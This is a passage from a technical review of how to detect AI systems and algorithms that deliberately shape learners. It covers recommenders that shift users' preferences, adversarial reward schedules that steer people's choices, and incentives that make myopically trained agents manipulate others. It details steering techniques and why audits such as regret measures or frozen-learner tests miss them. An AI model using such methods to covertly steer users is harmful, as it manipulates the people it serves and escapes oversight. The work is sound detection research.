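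The off condition should stop the other player from learning and change nothing else. A frozen player that follows tit-for-tat still answers defection with defection, so an agent may have a good reason to cooperate with it. If the agent cooperates equally in both conditions, ordinary reciprocity is enough to explain it, and D is correctly zero.

An investigator can change whether the other party learns, whether the agent believes that it does, or both.

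| | Agent believes the other party learns | Agent believes it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Other party learns | Planned shaping is possible and can succeed | Any shaping is accidental, trained-in or designed |
| Other party does not learn | The agent may attempt shaping but cannot succeed | No reason to attempt shaping |

The bottom row gives the cleanest test of planning. When the other party really learns, its behaviour soon changes, and so do the agent's immediate payoffs. The agent may then change its own behaviour in response to those payoffs, without considering what it is teaching. If only the agent's belief varies, the immediate payoffs stay equal throughout the experiment.

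### Listeners who try to train an algorithm

Cen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, with people as the shapers and a recommendation algorithm as the supposed learner. In their model, a naive user does whatever is most enjoyable with the current song, regardless of what they believe about the algorithm or how many recommendations are still to come. A strategic user also considers how each action will affect later recommendations, so both factors affect what they do.

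The analysis covered 657 of the 750 people recruited online and excluded those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants used a custom music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. Each had two five-minute sessions, and the player chose songs at random for everyone in both, so nobody's behaviour affected which songs it chose.

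At the start, the researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. In the first session, the researchers told everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second session, they gave each participant one of three descriptions of the algorithm. One did not explain how it learned, one said it would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and one said it would give more weight to how long people listened.

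The table lists average effects per session. Other clicks include pausing and jumping to another part of a song.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| "Likes matter more", compared with no information | +2.9 | Not significant | Not significant |
| "Listening time matters more", compared with no information | −3.0 | Not significant | Not significant |

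Participants told that likes mattered used the two buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues report a ratio of 1.9 in their abstract, but these averages give about 1.8. Roughly half the gap comes from participants who used the buttons less because they thought something else mattered. Participants who expected recommendations also spent about a fifth less time on each song, which suggests they gave up some listening to provide more feedback.

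#### Could the participants have been trying to please the researchers?

Participants sometimes guess what an experimenter hopes to see and do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Telling people that an algorithm watches their likes could easily cause one. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why a demand effect can't be the main explanation.

Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess that expecting recommendations was the important difference. The description that led people to expect recommendations didn't mention which actions the algorithm tracked, yet it affected all five measured outcomes. People who were told about listening time also used fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. The changes also differed by age. Expecting recommendations added 5.6 quick skips among participants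 under 35 and only 1.3 among older ones.

The argument from age is the weakest, because younger and older people could have different ideas about how to please a researcher. The argument from the study's purpose is much better, but it doesn't rule out that people who expect a personal reward simply pay more attention, which could produce more clicks of every kind.

If participants were planning to steer the algorithm, and not just paying attention to what they were told it tracked, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to that information. Cen and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the other participants. They suggest that people already believed likes were the most effective signal, so an incentive led them to use more likes whatever the description said. Habit may also have played a part, because people who steer their own recommenders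 every day may do the same in an experiment where they gain nothing from it. The experiment shows clearly that beliefs about an algorithm change how people use it, but less clearly that each change was part of a plan.

Participants' explanations help fill this gap. In a survey after the experiment, many described strategies for the platforms they usually use, such as ignoring songs they liked so that they wouldn't hear too many similar ones, or opening links in a private window. About 47% reported clear attempts to steer an algorithm, 28% reported none, and the rest were unclear. The percentages are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

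### Teaching in repeated games

Economists use the term "strategic teaching" for planned shaping in games. Their usual baseline is the short-run best response, the action that earns a player the most in the current round given what they expect the other player to do. A teacher gives up some of that payoff to change what the other player will expect later.

*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) models a mixture of adaptive players, who learn only from their own experience, and sophisticated players, who forecast what others will do. A far-sighted sophisticated player forecasts several rounds ahead and chooses the plan with the highest discounted total payoff, even if that means teaching the adaptive players. On data that included repeated trust games, this model described and predicted behaviour better than one with only adaptive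 players.

A teaching model's better fit is only indirect evidence of teaching. For example, a player may honour someone's trust out of honesty, with no thought of the next round. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) therefore first used one-shot games to measure how many people behaved honestly or aggressively with no later rounds to influence. Across 28 sessions and 25,000 observations, the teaching model then fitted only modestly better than a rival model in which players make mistakes and expect one another to make them, so the rival remains plausible.

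#### Asking players what they expect

In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) measured expectations directly. They had 64 students play two games with three actions per player, for 20 rounds each, keeping the same partner throughout a game. Each round, students chose an action and stated how likely their partner was to choose each of theirs, earning money for accurate forecasts. The researchers could then work out each student's short-run best response from these stated beliefs. Each game had exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomised, and that was the natural outcome to teach a partner.

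In one pair, the column player chose the equilibrium action for the first five rounds, although another action was a better response to that player's stated beliefs. The column player stopped in round six, just as the row player first tried the equilibrium action. The column player then resumed choosing it, though it was still not the short-run best response, and both players stayed at the equilibrium from round nine. About half of all pairs settled at the equilibrium. The player who got there first had typically started choosing the equilibrium action three or four rounds before it became that player's best response. The partner's actions and beliefs changed at about the same time.

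Stubbornness could also make someone repeat an action. When students repeated an action other than the equilibrium one four or more times, they had usually started because it was their best response (36 of 50 cases). When they repeated the equilibrium action in pairs that never settled, they had started for that reason in only 3 of 12 cases.

Teachers whose partners didn't respond gave up after 5.6 rounds on average. Hyndman and colleagues traced many of these failures to partners who changed their beliefs too slowly. In their model of a partner's beliefs, each round counts w times as much as the one after it. In the first game, w averaged 0.56 among partners who followed a teacher to the equilibrium and 0.85 among players in pairs that never settled. Suppose a partner has seen another action for five rounds and will switch once they think the equilibrium action is more than two-thirds likely.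 They will switch after two rounds of teaching if w is 0.56, but only after five if w is 0.85. A teacher may therefore give up just before a slow partner would have responded.

#### Removing the reward for teaching

The researchers also had other students play with a new, anonymous partner in every round. A partner could still learn, but the teacher would seldom benefit. The table compares the first ten rounds.

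| | Same partner | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| First game: equilibrium action in all choices | 56.7% | 28.5% |
| First game: equilibrium action among choices that were not best responses | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| Second game: equilibrium action in all choices | 45.8% | 14.5% |
| Second game: equilibrium action among choices that were not best responses | 46.3% | 33.3% |

Equilibrium play fell sharply in both games. The rows about choices that were not best responses measure teaching more directly. Hyndman and colleagues write that the rate of these choices fell in all cases, but it rose in the first game. Players in that game could reach equilibrium a different way, by repeatedly ruling out actions that were never worth choosing, which was not possible in the second game. With new partners, they chose the equilibrium action 93% of the time by rounds 51 to 60, compared with 6% in the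 second game.

The second game also has a weakness, because its 46.3% may be no higher than chance. Hyndman and colleagues compare it with one third, the rate they would expect if students picked among three actions at random. But a student who misses the best response by accident has only two actions left, so if the equilibrium action is rarely the best response early on, accidents alone could bring the rate close to one half. The 61.8% in the first game is above even that. The first game therefore shows one sign of teaching, a rate above chance, and the second shows the other, a fall in the rate with new partners.

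The last round of a game also removes the reward for teaching. Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fehr and colleagues in which both players could do better than in equilibrium if the column player kept choosing an action that was not a short-run best response. Six of the 27 pairs settled on this outcome, and in all six the column player switched to the short-run best response in the final round. The immediate payoffs had not changed, so the switch shows that these players had been thinking about the future. However, the final round also removes any chance of retaliation, so they may have kept to the earlier action only to avoid punishment, without intending to teach anyone.

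#### Shaping that costs nothing

Comparing an agent's moves with its short-run best responses can miss a shaper completely. In the game with Top and Bottom, both actions earn the agent 0 while the learner plays Left. Once the learner moves to Right, Bottom earns 2 and Top loses 2. Every move in the profitable schedule is therefore a short-run best response, even though the schedule exploits the learner.

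An investigator can deal with this by making shaping slightly reduce the agent's immediate reward. Suppose the agent earns an extra 0.01 points whenever it plays Bottom. If it plays Top for the first 500 rounds, it gives up 5 points but makes about 900 later. It would have no reason to give up those 5 points if the learner were frozen at Left. A planning agent that knew which learner it faced would therefore start with Top against the one that learns and with Bottom against the frozen one.

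### Training with a short or a long horizon

To test for trained-in shaping, the investigator trains the same type of agent twice, once to maximise only its immediate reward and once to maximise its reward over a longer period, and compares how much each agent influences the learner. The agent trained on immediate reward gets no credit for later reward that comes from changing the learner. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of addiction, which a recommender can't cause in a single step but might cause over many.

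An incentive can exist without affecting what an agent learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive revealed if an agent with enough capacity and training would learn the incentivised behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A myopic recommender may have an incentive to change its users, but the incentive stays hidden because its training does not account for later effects.

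An agent may fail to pursue an incentive just because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that an agent should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one, a program predicts two numbers in every round. Both vary around zero, the first with variance σ² and the second with variance 1, so the best prediction for each within a round is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes σ² from it in the next. If σ² is 1, always predicting zero for both gives a total expected error of 2 per round, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25.

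Ordinary training, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error, passed this test because it did not act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that predicted more than 0.5 had lower errors at the end of an interval, so this process could spread them. Adding it led to high rates of failure. The program consisted of two adjustable numbers and had no beliefs. Its surroundings responded to it but included no other learner. The same selection could still favour a program that changes a person.

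A second test showed that making an agent myopic is hard. The agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set training to count only the immediate reward, which should have led to constant defection. Population-based training and Q-learning both sometimes failed this test. An investigator who wants a myopic baseline therefore has to check that the agent ignores future rewards, because giving them zero weight in training isn't always enough.

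In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, population-based training led to earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests than ordinary training. It also changed the user base more for the same level of performance, so the extra drift was not just a side effect of better predictions. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it shows how the training method affects the amount of change, but not whether real users would respond the same way.

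They also tried moving each program to a different copy of its surroundings after every step, so that another program would benefit from any change it had made. This resembles giving players new partners. It removed the incentive in the two simple tests but didn't work well in the simulated recommender.

These results matter for anyone who judges a system by its training objective alone. A company might train every version of a recommender only on immediate clicks, then keep the version that retained the most users after a month. This selection would work like population-based training and could favour versions that shape their users, even though each was trained to be myopic.

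A difference between myopic and far-sighted agents can have causes other than shaping, because a longer horizon also helps an agent plan its own moves. To separate the two, an investigator can train both types again with a frozen learner and calculate

(far-sighted − myopic, with a learner that updates) − (far-sighted − myopic, with a frozen learner)

where each term measures how often the agent chooses the suspect behaviour. If a long horizon makes the behaviour more common only when the learner updates, the agent's training rewarded it for changing the learner. The ShapeLLM experiments contained only the first half of this comparison, and their two agents differed in more than the horizon.

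### When the tests give the wrong answer

A test that switches the learning off can miss shaping that has become a habit. A person who has often steered a recommender may keep using the same tricks when they no longer work, as some participants in the music experiment may have done when they had no recommendations to expect. A trained program may do the same if every party it met in training could learn, because its training never rewarded it for treating a frozen party differently. In both cases D is close to zero, although the behaviour exists because it once changed a learner. With a program, the investigator can train a new copy with a learner that never updates and see whether the behaviour still develops.

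An agent may also fail to notice the switch. Suppose a learner cooperates half the time, and the agent's usual methods would raise this to 70%. The agent needs about 25 rounds before the missing 20-point rise exceeds two standard errors. Until then, even a careful planner has little reason to stop using those methods. An investigator can tell the agent about the switch, but then has to check that the agent understood and believed the explanation.

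A change in behaviour can mislead too, because switching off the learning often changes something else. A frozen learner is more predictable, so an agent may behave differently just because its opponent is easier to beat. The investigator can guard against this by leaving the learning on and varying how much the agent gains from the learner's change. Hyndman and colleagues describe an experiment with four games in which students could teach a partner to move from a poor equilibrium to a better one. When the move brought a large gain, 92% to 95% of the choices in the first ten rounds that were not best responses were attempts to reach the better equilibrium. When the gain was smaller, the figure was 84% if teaching meant giving up little payoff and 74% if it meant giving up more.

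## Laboratory experiments that steer human learners

Testing a detection method requires cases in which investigators already know whether one agent deliberately shaped another. Some laboratory experiments provide such cases, because researchers built algorithms specifically to steer people's choices. The researchers also know every reward the algorithms assigned, including those the participants never saw.

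### Steering with the order of rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to steer people's choices using only the timing of rewards. Each participant chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward, but not what the other option would have paid. Competitors decide which trials carry a reward on each option. They try to make participants choose one option, the target, as often as possible, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option.

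Someone who always chose the target would earn 25 rewards, the same as someone who always chose the other option. These equal totals make a strong baseline. If the target carried more rewards, people would have a good reason to prefer it, and it would be hard to tell how much the order of the rewards had added. If the rewards came in random order and the target's side of the screen was also random, participants would choose the target half the time on average. A reliable departure from 50% must therefore come from the order.

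A static schedule fixes all the rewards in advance, while a dynamic schedule sets the rewards for each trial based on the participant's earlier choices. Dan and Loewenstein first simulated both kinds on a Q-learning program. A simple static schedule, with the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, led the program to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, and a dynamic one reached 70%. Static and dynamic schedules optimised for a different model of choice, called CATIE, reached only 53% and 52% respectively.

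The organisers then tested the competitors' entries on 3,521 people, assigning more participants to the schedules that were doing well. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, a schedule based on CATIE did better than those based on Q-learning or intuition. Technion UK (2025) reported the result as evidence that mathematical models can influence people more effectively than psychological intuition can.

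Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, complicate that conclusion. They entered two versions of a dynamic algorithm, RaCaS, based on the hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns. Participants chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other, more than with any other entry. The confidence intervals for the differences suggest a rate of about 65% for the best static schedule. Both results can be true if the CATIE schedule won among the static entries, which could not adapt to participants' choices.

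RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before making the rewards more frequent again. If the participant tries the other option, RaCaS pauses the pattern until they return to the target. It assigns rewards to the other option mostly on trials when it predicts the participant will choose the target, and assigns the rest at the end of the session.

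Random order would give 50%, the best static schedule about 65% and RaCaS about 70%. A schedule that used no information about the participant could therefore achieve roughly three quarters of RaCaS's effect. Adapting to the participant may not explain all of the remaining quarter, since the schedules also differed in how regular their rewards were. *Behind RaCaS* explains that the same team's static entries grouped the target's rewards early. Those entries did less well than RaCaS, but they too differed from it in both adaptation and reward regularity.

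Equal totals also don't guarantee that participants see equal rewards. RaCaS participants found roughly 19 of the target's 25 rewards and 6 or 7 of the other option's 25. The target yielded about 0.27 rewards per choice and the other option about 0.21, so a participant who went by experience alone would have concluded that the target was better.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

Competitors could design a schedule by hand. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the design in three steps.

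First, the researchers recorded people doing an ordinary version of a task, or used existing records, and trained a recurrent neural network, called the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the learner model, because training it on people would have taken far too many trials. The learner model's parameters stayed fixed, but its internal state still changed with every reward, so it continued to imitate a person who was learning. Third, the adversary played new participants. After each choice, the learner model updated its estimate of the participant's state, and the adversary used that estimate to choose what the participant would see next.

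They applied the method to three tasks. The first was the competition task, with a learner model trained on data from Dan and Loewenstein's earlier tests. In the second, called go/no-go, participants press a key when they see a common signal and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary tries to cause mistakes by choosing when the rare signal appears. In this task it received no information about the participant, so its schedule depended only on the trial number and the signals already used.

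The third was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, who played the trustee and returned some share. One version of the adversary, MAX, tried to earn as much as possible, and another, FAIR, tried to make both players' total earnings equal.

| Task | People used to fit the learner model | People who faced the adversary | Limit on the adversary | Result |
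|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, 100 trials | 484 | 157 | 25 rewards on each option | Target chosen 70% of the time, against 50% by chance |
| Go/no-go, 350 trials | 770 | 139 | Rare signal on 10% of trials | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random order |
| Trust game, 10 rounds | 232 | 209 (MAX), 155 (FAIR) | Five possible repayments, from 0% to 100% | MAX earned more than a random trustee, and FAIR left a smaller gap in earnings |

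In the first task, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the learner model favoured the target, the adversary rewarded that choice less often and put rewards on the other option when the model was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated participants tried the other option once, got no reward and went straight back to the target. The adversary then placed a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

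Each adversary was much more successful against the kind of learner it was trained on. The adversary trained on the model of human learners led that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but led a model of Q-learners to do so only 55.2% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary on Q-learning programs. It led such programs to choose the target 73.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the human model. Testing an adversary on a different kind of learner could therefore miss most of its effect.

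### Which comparisons would have caught the steering

Measuring regret would not have exposed RaCaS. Choosing either option in every trial would have earned 25 rewards, and RaCaS participants earned about 25.4 on average, so the average participant had no regret. Swap regret doesn't help either, because replacing every choice of the target with the other option means choosing the other option in every trial, which again yields 25. Assigning the same number of rewards to both options makes the competition a clean test of timing, but it also removes the sign of influence that a regret audit looks for.

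The Stackelberg value fails for a different reason, which is that no schedule can exceed it. Suppose the agent's fixed policy gives each option a one-in-four chance of a reward in every trial. Both options are then equally good responses, and because the Stackelberg value breaks ties in the agent's favour, it is 100% target choices. Comparing people's choices under the schedule with the choices people actually make when rewards come in random order does reveal the steering.

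Random order is a less convincing baseline in the other two tasks. In the go/no-go task, people who saw the rare signal at random times made more mistakes on it later in the session, and the adversary put more of the rare signals late. Some of the 2.2 extra errors may therefore have come from testing people when they were already prone to slip, rather than from changing how they responded. An investigator could check by weighting the random-order group's error rate at each point in the session by the adversary's schedule. If this predicted 11.7 errors, the adversary would only have exploited the participants' own drift.

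The researchers also did not assign people to the two groups at random. They recruited the adversary group after collecting the random-order data. In both groups, they excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary pushed some people over that limit, the exclusion would make the adversary's effect look smaller than it was.

In the trust game, the comparison trustee picked one of five repayments at random, as does the live demonstration that Dezfouli and colleagues describe. On average it returned half the tripled investment, keeping 1.5 units for each unit invested. A trustee that always returned 25% would keep 2.25 units, or 50% more, if people invested the same amount. MAX could therefore earn more than the random trustee just by returning less. To show that MAX gained by teaching people to trust it, an investigator would need to compare it with a trustee that always returns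 the most profitable fixed percentage.

MAX's behaviour over the ten rounds is better evidence that it shaped the investors' behaviour. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When an early investment was very low, it sometimes returned as much as 75%, giving up immediate earnings to encourage larger investments. Its training rewarded total earnings over the game, so this pattern is consistent with MAX having learned to shape investors during training.

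A test that switches off the participant's learning, as the tests for deliberate shaping do, would not have detected the go/no-go adversary or any static schedule in the competition, because none of them responds to the participant.

For schedules that do adapt, a yoked control would help isolate the effect of adapting to the individual. The experimenter offers a second participant the exact sequence of rewards that the algorithm produced for the first, so only the first participant's choices affect the sequence. If the first group chooses the target more often than the second, the difference comes from adaptation. This would show how much of RaCaS's five-point lead over the best static schedule came from adapting to participants and how much from its regular pattern.

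The effect is much easier to detect in a group than in one person. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an average bias 1.16 standard deviations above chance, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Some participants hardly favoured the target, and someone who isn't being steered may also prefer one option, so a count of one person's choices is weak evidence of steering.

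In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a detector for individual users on the same kinds of choice and go/no-go tasks. They fit a very small neural network, with four hidden units, to a person's record and compute its fixed points, the states where the network would settle if the same event, such as choosing one option and getting nothing, happened repeatedly. Under adversarial schedules, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11, so repeated unrewarded choices left the modelled person with the opposite preference. An auditor would flag a user whose fixed point lies outside the range found in ordinary use.

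The method has the advantage of looking at how a person responds to rewards, not only at what they choose. But 36% of participants resisted the steering, so a normal reading doesn't mean that nobody tried. An unusual reading doesn't establish an adversary either, because an odd reward schedule could change how people respond without anyone planning it. A good test of the detector would include schedules that happen to group rewards early or in regular patterns, and count how often they trigger false alarms.

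### Language models as learners

Language models would be cheaper test subjects than people, but they may not learn in the same way. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns (2025)* compared them with 110 people on choice tasks of 100 trials and found that the models showed human biases but learned differently. An adversary trained for Q-learners largely failed against a model of people, so similar biases are not enough to show that a schedule or detector tested on language models would also work on people.

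Language models can also be the target. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), human teams subjected to attacks that used reinforcement learning scored lower than teams that faced no attack. The researchers also had language models decide how much influence each team member should have. DeepSeek-R1 did this better than the people and the other models, yet it and o3-mini, which both reason step by step before answering, were the most vulnerable to the attacks. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which tests language models on choices between two options, recommends multi-round trust tasks to find out how they adapt to strategic feedback.

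### Small stakes and short sessions

Participants in the competition received $0.40 plus one cent for each reward. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time under RaCaS found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. The difference was worth about three cents, so people had little reason to work out what the algorithm was doing. With more money at stake, they might have checked the other option more often and found its hidden rewards, or held on to the pattern more firmly because it seemed safe.

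Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard 70% as a lower bound on what RaCaS could achieve, because they chose several of its settings arbitrarily. Better settings might well raise the figure in the same task. They also acknowledge that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, where people can take advice, compare services or leave.

None of these results shows how long the influence lasts. A participant may choose the target 70 times in 100 and have no preference the next day. Adding 50 trials with the rewards in random order would show whether the preference persists after the steering stops, and a second session a week later would show whether the person still has it.

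## Comparison with the drift that preferences undergo anyway

Random rewards worked as a baseline in the laboratory because participants had no reason to prefer either option. Tastes in news or music have no neutral midpoint, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed natural drift as a baseline for recommenders.

### Natural preference shifts

They call this drift natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes in a user who can access and take in all available content and freely decides what to look at. No such user exists, so in practice they use the preferences a person would develop with a random recommender, which gives each slate the same mix of items as the whole catalogue. A random slate still limits what the user sees, but nobody has chosen it to influence or retain that user.

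Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the idea to any AI system. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. They also assume an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing. A system that follows policy π influences the person if

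P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

where H is the number of steps. The definition compares whole paths, so it also covers a system that leads someone off course and then back again. It makes no distinction between a tiny influence and a huge one, so an investigator also needs a measure of size.

### Estimating preferences that nobody can see

To get from recorded choices to hidden preferences, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe each user's preferences u and each item x as lists of numbers. The user's engagement with an item is u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. They then assume a choice model, a formula for how likely the user is to pick each item:

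P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in slate s) · e^(β u·x)

The number β measures how consistently the user picks what they like best. Suppose a slate has equal shares of two items, one with an engagement of 1 and the other with 0. The user picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4.

Next, they train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network takes a user's history and returns a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The researchers combine this distribution with the choice model and the next slate to predict the user's next choice. Training raises the probability that these predictions assign to the choices users actually made, so the network can learn how preferences change without being given any preferences as data.

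The researchers use simulation to predict how a new recommender would affect users. The recommender produces a slate, then the researchers draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. They average many simulations to get the expected preferences at each step.

A simulation that starts from users' present preferences would miss any changes the current recommender has already caused. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. They can then simulate the same user with a random feed from the beginning. This was the hardest part of the method, and the estimates of how particular users' preferences would have developed were somewhat less accurate than the other predictions, even on simulated users.

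### The distance measure

Write u_t for the user's preferences at step t under the recommender, n_t for the preferences the user would have had under natural drift, and x_t for the item the user chose under the recommender. The distance between the two histories is

D = Σ E[u_t·x_t − n_t·x_t], summed over all steps t

Both terms use the same items, so D is the engagement the recommender achieved minus the engagement those items would have had if the user's preferences had drifted naturally.

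In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and u·x is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences to 270° and the user picks an item at 270°, but natural drift would have taken them to 80°. The engagement is 1. Under the drifted preferences it would be cos 190°, or −0.98, so this step adds 1.98 to D, where the most any step can add is 2.

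D can miss differences between the user's actual preferences and the drifted ones, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the item lies at 130°, the user's preferences at 100° and the drifted preferences at 160°, both sets of preferences are 30° from the item. The step then adds nothing to D, even though the two sets are 60° apart. A step can also subtract from D, when the chosen item would have suited the drifted preferences better than the actual ones, and this can offset increases from other steps.

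Chance can also make D positive without any influence. Suppose the random feed leaves a user at either 60° or 100° with equal probability, and the user always picks an item that matches their preferences exactly, so engagement is 1 per step. The same choices average (1 + cos 40°)/2, or 0.88, when scored with the preferences from a separate run of the same feed. The random recommender therefore differs from itself by 0.12 per step, or 1.2 over ten steps. An investigator should calculate this figure first and treat it as the zero point.

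### The 2022 simulation

The simulated records contained 10,000 interaction histories of 10 steps each. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 of them and checked it on the remaining 2,500. They then evaluated each recommender on 1,000 runs.

The simulated users started with preferences near 130°. At every step, their preferences moved towards ones that they expected later feeds to satisfy more easily, and they expected those feeds to resemble the current one. The consistency of their choices, β, peaked at two points on the circle, reaching 1 near 80° and 4 near 270°. A recommender can earn more engagement from users who choose consistently, so both points attracted users. With a random feed, most users drifted towards 80°. A far-sighted recommender concentrated them near 270°, and a myopic one pushed them the same way but less strongly.

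The researchers also trained penalised versions of both recommenders. The objective was engagement minus two weighted distances, one measured from users' initial preferences and the other from their naturally drifted preferences. If each distance has a weight of 1/3, the objective is an equal mixture of engagement measured by users' current, initial and naturally drifted preferences.

The table gives totals per run. The distances are calculated from the engagement figures that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues report, each of which has a standard error below 0.1.

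| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement judged by drifted preferences | Distance from drift | Distance from initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 | 7.57 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2.59 |
| Penalised far-sighted | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 | −0.93 |

Users of the far-sighted recommender engaged most with the items it offered, but they would have disliked those items on balance if their preferences had drifted naturally. The penalty removed more than nine-tenths of that recommender's distance from natural drift. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call slight, though a company might disagree.

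The penalty had little effect on the myopic recommender, because a slate changes preferences only after the user has seen it, and a recommender trained on immediate results is not rewarded for avoiding a later shift.

These distances rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users change, whereas a real investigator would have only the network's estimates. Under those estimates, the far-sighted recommender's distance from drift was 3.53 instead of 8.58, and the penalised version's was 1.54 instead of 0.71. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the two shrank to a quarter of its true size. On this evidence, the method can rank recommenders but may badly understate how far one of them moves people.

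#### Initial preferences as the baseline

Both baselines rank the four recommenders the same way, because the far-sighted one moved users far from both where they started and where they were heading. The baselines disagree when a recommender keeps users' preferences from drifting. Suppose a user would have drifted from 130° to 80°, but a recommender keeps them at 130° by showing them items at 130°. The distance from initial preferences is zero, while the distance from drift is 1 − cos 50°, or 0.36 per step. If the user instead drifts to 80° and picks items there, the distance from initial preferences is 0.36, although nobody has influenced them.

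The negative figure in the table means that the items users chose suited their initial preferences better than their preferences at the time. The training objective rewarded this directly, because a third of it was engagement as judged by initial preferences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show how that kind of objective can trap people. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates each exposure at −100 while he doesn't believe the theories and at +100 once he does. If Bob believes them at the start, a system trained to satisfy his initial preferences will keep him believing. If he changes his mind, its best policy is to make him believe them again.

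### Distance from drift and purpose

The myopic recommender ended up 3.70 from natural drift even though its training gave no weight to future engagement. It offered whatever slate earned the most at that moment, users came to expect more of the same, and their preferences shifted to match. Distance from drift therefore measures the recommender's effect on preferences, and a large distance is not evidence that it was trying to change them.

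Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders gives better evidence about purpose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained both the same way, except that the far-sighted one gave engagement at the next step 99% of the weight of current engagement, and the myopic one gave it none. In this simulation, a slate can affect later engagement only by changing the user or by helping the recommender learn what the user likes. Most of the extra 4.88 points of distance therefore probably came from training that rewarded changes in users, which is shaping in the trained-in sense. Rerunning the experiment with users whose preferences never change would show how much of the difference in the recommenders' behaviour came from learning about the user.

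A myopic recommender can influence users more than one with a longer horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns clicks today but loses the user's trust later. A system trained on immediate clicks will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it, and this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In Bob's case, a longer horizon makes influence more likely. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them has to accept −100 once to earn +100 at every later step, so converting him is worthwhile only if the system has more than two steps.

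### Whether a random feed is neutral

A random feed is itself an intervention, and its contents depend on the catalogue. If a platform holds ten times as many football clips as chess clips, a user with a random feed sees ten times as much football as chess and may grow to like football through that exposure. The simulation avoided this problem because its content covered the circle evenly.

Variety can change people too. In the model of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), people learn what they like by trying things, and what they can learn depends on which things they have experienced together. Someone who has only ever heard the saxophone in jazz can't tell whether they like the instrument or the genre. A random feed would present the two separately, and the listener might discover a taste that they wouldn't have found by listening to an ordinary radio station.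 Natural preference shifts, as measured with a random feed, would include that discovery.

People who don't like a random feed may also stop using it. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest adding the option of choosing nothing. That would cover a user who skips a slate, but not one who goes to another platform. That user comes under the influence of a different recommender, so the random feed no longer approximates what happens to them.

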